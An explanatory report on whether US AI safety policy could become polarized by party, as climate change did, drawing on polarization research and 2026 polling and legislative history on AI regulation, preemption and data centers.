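# Partisan polarization and sorting as a risk for US AI safety policy

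## How does an issue become identified with one party, as climate change did?

Whether an issue divides Democrats from Republicans in the United States can change over time, and climate change is the standard example. In 1990, Republican and Democratic voters were about equally worried about global warming. By 2010, it divided them more than any other issue on a long list of national problems that the polling firm Gallup asked them about.

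Some people who work on AI safety study this history because they fear that AI safety policy could also become identified with one party. AI safety policy means laws and government action to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as required testing, incident reporting and human control. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on that fear, points out that the parties split over climate change even though campaigners appealed to everyone's children and everyone's planet.

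### Polarization, sorting and cues

Issue polarization here means growing disagreement between Democrats and Republicans on an issue. Partisan sorting means that people's views on an issue increasingly line up with their party, whether or not those views grow more extreme. The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who do, in percentage points.

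If an electorate has 50 voters in each party, and 25 in each support a rule, the partisan gap is zero. If 40 voters in one party and 10 in the other later support it, the gap is 60 percentage points (80% against 20%). Total support is still 50 out of 100, so someone who looked only at the total would miss the change.

Two parties can become divided over a rule because voters change their minds, as when 15 opponents in one party come to support it and 15 supporters in the other come to oppose it. The counts would be the same if those 30 voters kept their opinions and switched parties instead. A poll that questions a new sample each year cannot show whether voters changed their minds or their parties, which is a problem for the climate evidence.

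Neither route requires anyone to become more extreme. The political scientist Morris Fiorina makes this point about American politics as a whole in the Hoover Institution's *The Political Parties Have Sorted*. He argues that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have largely disappeared, while voters in the middle still exist and find neither party welcoming. In his view, only a "political class" of elected officials and a small number of activists has polarized. The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013) tries to rebut that view. Whoever is right, disagreement among politicians is separate from disagreement among voters. Roll-call votes and speeches are evidence of the first, and polls are evidence of the second.

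An issue becomes identified with a party through elite cues, which are signals from politicians, activists or media figures from which supporters learn what people on their side think. This is different from issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A party can own an issue even when there is little partisan gap in opinion on it. For example, voters in both parties may want clean air and still think Democrats are better at providing it.

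### The party-sorting account

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) sets out the leading explanation, which runs from the top down, and then tests it on climate opinion. In this account, activists began pulling the two parties' leaders and officeholders apart in the late 1970s, and did so faster in the 1990s. Party conflict spread to new issues while continuing over the old ones, a pattern political scientists call conflict extension. When a new issue arises, the two parties are therefore already opposed and ready to take it up.

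Next, voters take cues from people they trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) reviews decades of research on how voters form opinions about technical questions, which few of them have reason to study closely. Party is among the steadiest guides they have. Guber cites the political scientist John Zaller's general rule that the public's response has little to do with ideology while leaders agree, but that the public splits along party lines once leaders do.

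Voters then align their opinions with their party, either by adopting its position or by switching to a party that already shares theirs. Switching may account for more of this alignment. McCright and Dunlap quote work by Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman, who found that across many issues, voters were changing their party labels more than their opinions on different issues were becoming linked.

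Political scientists disagree about how far politicians lead voters and how far they follow them. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes a bottom-up version of the process, in which activists and primary voters push candidates towards more extreme positions. Activists start the process whether politicians mainly lead voters or mainly follow them.

### Climate change before and after 1990

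Environmental protection once had support in both parties. As Guber recounts, the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act passed the Senate with no votes against and the House with one. The 1990 amendments passed the Senate with 89 votes in favor and the House by 401 to 25. Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, voted for them. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, cosponsored the bill in the House. In 2015, as a senator, he brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to mock claims that the world was warming.

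That consensus was broad but not very deep. As early as 1974, Riley Dunlap and a co-author warned that businesses would not willingly bear the costs of regulation. Politicians also had less reason to stay united once public attention moved elsewhere.

According to McCright and Dunlap, by the early 1990s environmental groups, climate scientists and sympathetic officials had established global warming as a problem that deserved government attention. Conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians then organized against them. They saw the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro as the start of international regulation and a threat to free-market policies. Together with fossil fuel companies and their business allies, they attacked both the evidence and the proposed remedies. They promoted a small number of dissenting scientists, and American journalists, who habitually presented both sides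 of a story, gave those scientists far more coverage than their standing in the field warranted.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and their leaders took up the attack on climate science. Both sides campaigned hard before the December 1997 conference in Kyoto, which produced a treaty with mandatory limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Afterwards, many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking the science, which annoyed conservative activists. Climate change barely came up in the 2000 presidential campaign, but when it did, Al Gore called for urgent action and George W. Bush questioned the evidence.

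Officials in the Bush administration challenged climate science from inside the government. Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* appeared in 2006, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the United Nations' climate science panel. This made a former Democratic presidential nominee the best-known advocate of climate action. By the 2010 elections, as the conservative Tea Party movement rose, doubt about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates, and federal climate legislation had stalled.

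Voters lagged well behind politicians in dividing over climate change. When Gallup asked in 1997 whether the effects of global warming had already begun, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said yes, according to figures that Dunlap and colleagues compiled. Ten years later, the magazine *National Journal* asked members of Congress whether it was proven beyond a reasonable doubt that human activity was warming the Earth. McCright and Dunlap report that 95% of the 41 Democrats who answered agreed, compared with 13% of the 31 Republicans, a gap of 82 points. Among voters in the same year, 75% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause, a gap of 29 points. The questions were worded differently and the sample from Congress was small, but so large a difference between the gaps is hard to attribute to wording, and is what one would expect if politicians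 had divided first.

### The 2001–2010 polls

McCright and Dunlap combined ten Gallup polls, one from each March from 2001 to 2010. Gallup interviewed between 1,000 and 1,060 adults by telephone for each poll. The study used four of Gallup's questions: whether the effects of global warming had already begun, whether human pollution was the main cause, whether the respondent worried about it a great deal, and whether it would seriously threaten the respondent's way of life.

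Over the decade, the share of Democrats who said that warming had begun rose from 60% to 70%, while the share of Republicans fell from 49% to 29%. The partisan gap widened from 11 points to 41. The national figure moved only from 54% to 50%, with a peak of 61% in 2008. This is a real case of the 100-voter example, except that Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats.

Raw percentages can mislead. Republicans might have grown older over the decade, for instance, and older people were less likely to think that warming had begun. McCright and Dunlap therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. For each question it took this form:

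log-odds of a yes = a + b₁ × party + b₂ × year + b₃ × (party × year) + other factors

The five-point party scale ran from Republican to Democrat and excluded pure independents. The other factors were ideology, education, self-reported understanding of global warming, sympathy with the environmental movement, gender, age, race, income and churchgoing. A positive value for b₃, the key coefficient, would mean that party made more difference each year.

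The interaction between party and year was positive and statistically significant on all four questions. It was largest, at 0.037, on whether warming had begun, and roughly half that on the other three. This figure covers only one year and one step on the party scale, so the effect over the whole decade and the whole scale is much larger. In the model, with other factors equal, a Democrat's odds of saying that warming had begun were only slightly above a Republican's in 2001, but between four and five times as high by 2010.

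The partisan gap was wider among people with more education, which suggests that ignorance did not cause it. Over the ten years combined, 59% of Democrats without a college degree said warming had begun, compared with 40% of Republicans without one, a gap of 19 points. Among graduates, the figures were 79% and 45%, a gap of 34 points. The gap varied even more with self-reported understanding of global warming. It was 18 points among people who claimed less than a very good understanding. Among those who said they understood it very well, 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought warming had begun, a gap of 42 points. These Republicans were less likely to think so than Republicans who claimed to know less.

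McCright and Dunlap explain this by where people get their information. Hardly anyone can check climate science personally, so people learn about it mostly by hearing more from sources they already trust, and since the early 1990s those sources had told Democrats and Republicans different things. A Democrat who followed the subject closely heard more from Gore and the scientific academies, while a Republican heard more from conservative radio and Senator Inhofe. Education and interest increased how much of these messages people heard. The measure of understanding may be misleading, since absorbing a party's message can itself make a person feel well informed.

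### Did leaders move voters?

The parties' views on global warming could have diverged because of changes in who called themselves Republicans, rather than because of politicians' influence. A reviewer raised this possibility with McCright and Dunlap. They found that Republican identification declined very slightly between 2003 and 2010 (its correlation with year was −0.028) and that the remaining Republicans were slightly more conservative, older and richer. Their model already accounted for these changes, but it could not account for people who left the party because they believed in global warming. Such departures alone could have lowered the share of believers among Republicans from 49% to 29% only if about 28 of every 100 Republicans had left, all of them believers. Many Republicans must have changed their minds, or new ones must have joined already doubtful.

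Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, combining answers to six questions about environmental worries, including global warming, into a score from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat scored about one point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The difference was about two points by 2000 and about four and a half by 2010. In the 2010 poll, Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried far more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried far less than other Republicans. Guber concluded that nothing in the subject itself sets the parties against each other, and that people divide as they learn where their side stands.

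The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. People who follow an issue learn about the proposed remedies as well as their leaders' views, and might object to the remedies without any prompting. Guber acknowledged that the Gallup data did not permit "a full and convincing test". An earlier result also conflicts with Guber's. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the 1997 debate over Kyoto, and found the partisan divide stronger among people who knew *little* about global warming. Perhaps such people had no settled view when leaders began to speak in 1997, while by 2010 the uninformed were mostly people who had not been listening, but this is a guess.

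Robert Brulle and colleagues, whose work Guber reviews, ran a better test. They combined 74 polls from 2002 to 2010 and controlled for extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage and campaigning by advocates. The two strongest effects came from Congress: statements by Democrats raised public concern, and roll-call votes by Republicans lowered it. Outside events may still have moved politicians and voters together. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a computer analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that what legislators said about climate change shifted with news stories and outside events.

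Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Politicians argue about climate change far more than about evolution. If distrust of science alone explained conservatives' doubts, following the news should affect both beliefs equally. Tesler found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Comparisons over time and between countries, along with an experiment, also supported the conclusion that political elites shape doubts about climate change.

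Voters can also respond to cues from the opposing party. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tracked climate scepticism across nearly 200 polls and compared it with the content of news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. An experiment with 3,000 Americans further supported their interpretation that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. If that is right, a prominent Democrat who campaigns for action can widen the partisan gap even if Republican politicians say nothing about the issue.

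The best rival explanation does not depend on leaders. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) proposed that people doubt a problem when they dislike its proposed solution. In the paper's climate experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast. When it relied on the free market, such as through new green technology, 55% did. Democrats gave the same answers either way. Liberals showed a similar tendency on guns, where supporters of gun control played down violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, too few for the percentages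 to be precise.

Four experiments in *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) have since supported the idea. They used issues on which liberals and conservatives started out equally concerned. Once the researchers attached a liberal or a conservative solution to an issue, the two groups' levels of concern diverged, because people exaggerated the problem when they liked the solution and downplayed it when they didn't.

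Solution aversion explains why Republicans in particular became the doubters, which the cue account leaves open. But regulation was already an obvious remedy for warming in 1990 and at Kyoto in 1997, when the partisan gap was close to nothing, so a long-standing dislike of regulation cannot by itself explain a gap that opened mainly after 2001. Voters may have learned only later what the remedies were, but then it matters who taught them. The two accounts fit together fairly well if they describe different stages. Conservative activists and companies disliked the remedies early and organized against them, and most voters took sides after their leaders did. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives a similar account, in which the remedies threatened particular industries, those industries spent decades branding the cause as left-wing, and the remedies also happened to match what the left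 already wanted. There is good evidence that leaders' cues moved voters, but nobody has shown how much of the gap those cues account for.

### The gap in 2026

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* extends the series to March 2026. Together with earlier figures from McCright and Dunlap and from Dunlap and colleagues, it gives the following shares of Americans who say the effects of global warming have already begun.

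| Year | Democrats | Republicans | All adults | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 54% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 61% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 50% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 59% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 61% | 54 |

The gap narrowed between 2010 and 2016 as more Republicans said that warming had begun, and then widened past its old peak. The national figure in 2026 is the same as in 2008.

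*Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports similar results from a separate Pew Research Center poll of 3,524 adults that same month. In it, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, counting independents who lean to each party, said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. That gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. More educated Democrats are still more likely to hold this view, while education makes no difference among Republicans. Republicans do differ by age, with 48% of those under 30 saying that the federal government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup, which offers fewer answers on the cause of warming, finds a wider gap, with 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans blaming human activity. In 2001, the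 figures were 72% and 52%.

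## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk and regulation?

As of late 2026, most voters in both parties want the government to regulate AI and keep it under human control. Democrats are more worried about AI, while Republicans care more about staying ahead of China. The wider partisan gaps on AI risk and regulation are around 24 points, compared with 54 points on global warming, and on some questions there is almost no gap.

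### Worry about AI

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did, but the two parties are now about equally concerned. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%. It had been about 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2023, and was 1 point lower in June 2025. The June 2025 poll surveyed 5,023 adults.

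Pew repeated the question in June 2026 with 3,488 adults, and 52% were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks this figure down by age rather than party. The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even though between 2024 and 2026 concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Concern within each party may also have changed without changing the national figure.

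Two polls from September 2026 found that Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

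These gaps, in order −13, 1, 22 and 24 points, come from three different questions, so they don't establish that a partisan divide is opening as it did on climate. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot every day and still think AI companies are moving too fast. Pew's question also has a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people chose in 2026. YouGov's figure leaves out anyone who thinks the risks are serious but not *very* serious, so part of that gap may be a difference in intensity. Pew's own results aren't fully comparable over time either, because the 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were (Pew Research Center, 2026).

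Measuring change requires a question repeated in the same words, and the only such question with results by party shows Democrats becoming as wary of AI as Republicans by mid-2025. Democrats are probably now the warier party. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that would limit rapid AI development. Its question was similar to AP-NORC's question about speed, and it found no real gap between the parties. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of corporate reputations, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People often misremember their past opinions, but this result is consistent with Democrats having become warier than Republicans.

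The September polls also coincided with a burst of public warnings about catastrophic AI and angry posts by President Trump against "doomers" (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Some of the gap may be a reaction to that argument and may not last.

### Support for regulation

Few Republicans want the government to leave AI alone. In a Politico poll reported in May 2026 (*Poll*, 2026), only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies. Because those are very different policies, and companies could easily accept broad principles, the poll is better evidence that these voters oppose doing nothing than that they support any particular law.

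Polls of all voters find majority support for regulating AI. In a Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,074 likely voters on September 16–17 and 20, 2026, 64% said the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, and 26% said it should stay out of the way (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, summarized in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), also found that most voters wanted new regulations.

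Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little about AI in a survey covered by ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, but majorities of both parties said so (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans). With Trump in office, some Republicans may have felt the question was asking them to criticize their own president.

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on human control of AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Members of both parties also gave similar answers on protecting workers and promoting innovation. But respondents could rate every goal as very important without having to accept any trade-offs.

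*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on September 15–16, that made people choose between prioritizing safety and innovation in AI. Safety was the choice of 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, while 10% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose innovation.

That 7-point gap could easily be noise. A poll of this size usually includes only a few hundred people from each party. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), for example, breaks down a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is 6 or 7 points, even before allowing for weighting.

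The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, so it has a reason to choose favorable wording in its polls. Safety is easy to favor, especially over something as vague as innovation. But America's New Majority Project, which comes from the other side of American politics, also found majorities in both parties for limiting rapid development. Because groups with such different sympathies got similar results, biased wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

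### Competition with China

Agreement weakens when poll questions include the risk of losing ground to other countries. In a second Politico poll, from September 2026, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

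Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found more support for regulation than Politico's poll did. In its April 2026 survey, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The two polls were five months apart, but the wording may explain much of the difference. Change Research asked about "stricter rules", while Politico asked about slowing down, and voters may well think that companies can follow strict rules without slowing down much. America's New Majority Project also found that raising the prospect of Chinese leadership weakened support for restrictions, although still only a minority favored rapid development.

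In a June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was already ahead (43% to 30%), so the gap seems to reflect how much each party values the lead rather than a Republican belief that the US is losing. Age divided respondents more than party did on this question, with 56% of those aged 65 and over calling US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

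The AP-NORC poll shows the same pattern among other priorities. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. A proposal to test AI models for dangerous abilities need not involve any of these disagreements, but one to slow AI development involves at least the disagreement about China.

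### Trust in government and companies

Wanting the government to regulate AI is different from trusting it to do so well. Republicans and Democrats have swapped positions on trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 with answers to the same questions from 2024. The figures below are the shares who had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well.

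| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

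The parties probably switched positions on government because Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025 and people answered with the current administration in mind. The switch had happened by March 2025, when Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do it, so Democrats had not given up on regulation itself. A future Democratic president might well reverse the gap again. We can infer little from the gap about whether either party's voters would support a particular safety law, but it suggests that they would judge the law partly by who would enforce it.

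Many Republican voters in the September poll in *Trump and AI* either had not heard Trump's position on AI or disagreed with it. While 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. More of them thought Trump put innovation first (42%) than safety first (28%), although 73% put safety first themselves.

Republicans and Democrats do increasingly differ in their opinions of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The difference also widened for Nvidia, Meta and several other AI-related companies. It was only 1 point for Anthropic, even though Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.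 If voters simply followed the president, Republicans should have rated Anthropic lower, though many may not have heard about the dispute. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. It adds that younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs, which would lower Democrats' opinion of AI companies without any cue from politicians.

### Which party voters prefer on AI

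The public does not see either party as clearly better at handling AI. In July 2026, Pew asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on AI policy, and 51% said neither (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In the AP-NORC poll two months later, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

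Other September polls gave conflicting results on which party led on AI. Rasmussen reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, while a New York Times/Siena poll had Republicans ahead 42% to 40%, within its margin of error. Rothschild notes that AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led. They led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

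The polls differ in how many people chose a party, which helps reconcile their results. In the Times/Siena poll 82% did, compared with 44% in the AP-NORC poll, where "neither" was a more common answer than either party. Many Americans appear to have no strong preference and to divide about evenly if a pollster pushes them to pick. The Rasmussen result is harder to reconcile with the others, but one poll of likely voters isn't enough to show that a party owns the issue when two other polls from the same month found a tie.

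### Data centers and the midterms

AI was an issue in the November 2026 elections, mostly because of the data centers that run it. How much it mattered to voters depends on how pollsters measured it. Exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But in an October NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% called them the most important issue facing the country.

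These results are compatible, because a voter may treat prices, immigration, Trump and data centers all as major factors but can name only one issue as the most important. Reason also points out that voters' main objection to data centers is that they may raise electricity prices. Someone angry about an electricity bill could reasonably tell NBC that the cost of living was the top issue, an answer many voters gave. The exit polls show that many voters were thinking about data centers, but not that data centers decided many votes.

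Local ballot results are clearer evidence of what people wanted. Voters voted on 41 data-center measures, most of them bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning rules, and Reason reports that opponents of data centers won all but two. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. In the exit polls, most Republicans opposed one too, although they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

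Opposition to data centers doesn't amount to support for AI safety policy. A homeowner who votes against a data center because of noise or electricity prices would have the same reason if AI were perfectly safe. A ban in one county may just move construction to another, and it doesn't require testing or incident reporting. Someone can also consistently want both strict tests for AI models and plenty of data centers, particularly if they care about staying ahead of China.

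Voters also seem to favor Democrats more clearly on data centers than on AI in general. The advocacy group Climate Power said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, but CBS News likewise found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. On AI in general, neither party had a comparable lead in the Times/Siena or AP-NORC polls. Voters may therefore come to see Democrats as the better party on data centers while still seeing neither party as better at handling AI.

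## Have Republican and Democratic politicians taken opposite sides on AI safety?

Politicians are more divided by party over AI than voters are. Most Republicans in Congress favor light regulation, while most Democrats want stronger regulation. But the parties are further apart on data centers than on safety, and a Republican president got the largest AI companies to sign safety commitments in September 2026.

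### Partisan triggers in state legislatures

State legislatures dealt with AI before Congress did, and they offer the closest look at how party conflict over it begins. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four cases of AI legislation enacted between 2019 and 2022. They propose four partisan triggers, or features of a bill that make legislators divide by party: how it defines the problem, what policy tool it uses, which stakeholders support or fight it, and which existing policy area it falls under, such as criminal justice or consumer protection.

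Of the 129 legislators surveyed, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties disagreed about what regulation should look like, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation. Most other Republicans preferred looser government oversight, and just 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more AI expertise of its own.

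An Idaho law from 2019 shows how redefining a problem can prevent a partisan fight. It covers software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The original bill required proof that the tools were free of racial and other bias, and opponents denied that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, dropped that requirement and kept a rule that opened the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the revised bill unanimously.

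Two years later, Colorado required insurers to test their pricing algorithms for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the bill or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. The requirement was fairly mild, since insurers would do their own testing. In Colorado, unlike in Idaho, the debate stayed on racial discrimination, and business and civil rights groups took their usual sides.

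Colorado's next AI law was stricter but less partisan. In 2022 the state paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for this one. Six academics testified in favor, and only two industry witnesses testified against. Jacobson and colleagues also credit the bill's covering schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime.

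The disagreement in Illinois was over the policy tool. In 2019, legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and get their consent. In 2021, a small bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild rules was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step towards tougher rules and Republicans may accept it to avoid them.

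The survey is too small to support firm conclusions. Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators the researchers emailed took part, and roughly 43 of those were Democrats. With groups of that size, the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points, and the survey could easily have missed a 10-point gap on whether to start regulating. The case studies include only enacted laws, so they leave out bills that failed because of party conflict. They also differ in several ways. Idaho's bill had a Republican sponsor in a Republican state, and the bail industry, which stood to lose business to the new software, helped write it. Any of these factors might explain the unanimous vote as well as the shift from bias to transparency does.

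All of this happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when AI developers did little organized lobbying in the states. None of the four cases concerned severe harm from advanced AI. A rule about dangerous capabilities might avoid the fight over racial discrimination but still run into the disagreement about formal regulation.

### From bipartisan caucuses to an argument over "woke" AI

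Members of Congress also cooperated across party lines at first. They formed bipartisan AI caucuses in the House in 2017 and in the Senate in 2019. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations that December, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

The parties had already started to fight over White House AI policy. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, partly on the grounds that it imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That July he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that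 told agencies to buy only models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Biden's order, much like Idaho's first draft, had combined safety testing with an issue that already divided the parties, and revoking it also ended the testing requirement.

Vice President J.D. Vance gave Republicans a clear cue in February 2025, when he said at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. A few months later, the administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vance's objection came partly from suspicion of large technology companies. According to a 2024 issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, as a senator he had accused them of overstating AI's risks to win rules that would stifle competition, and had praised Lina Khan, the Democratic head of the Federal Trade Commission, for her antitrust work.

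### The preemption dispute

The longest federal fight has been over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, with no Democrats in favor. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium from the bill.

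The 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is weak evidence of overwhelming agreement on AI. The moratorium had attracted so much criticism that, in NOTUS's view, Senate Republicans had almost no choice but to oppose it. Senators could also have voted to let states write AI laws without wanting any particular law, or because they thought a ten-year ban with no federal standard in its place was excessive.

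Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so he also called for a legislative proposal to Congress.

Some Democrats are willing to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for a federal standard. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that combined national safety guidelines with three years of preemption. Although the draft had sponsors from both parties, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

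Pressure on Congress grew in September 2026, after cyber incidents raised fears of developers losing control of their models. Members of both parties floated proposals (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs before the election. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill on electricity costs, then failed too.

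### The White House Accord

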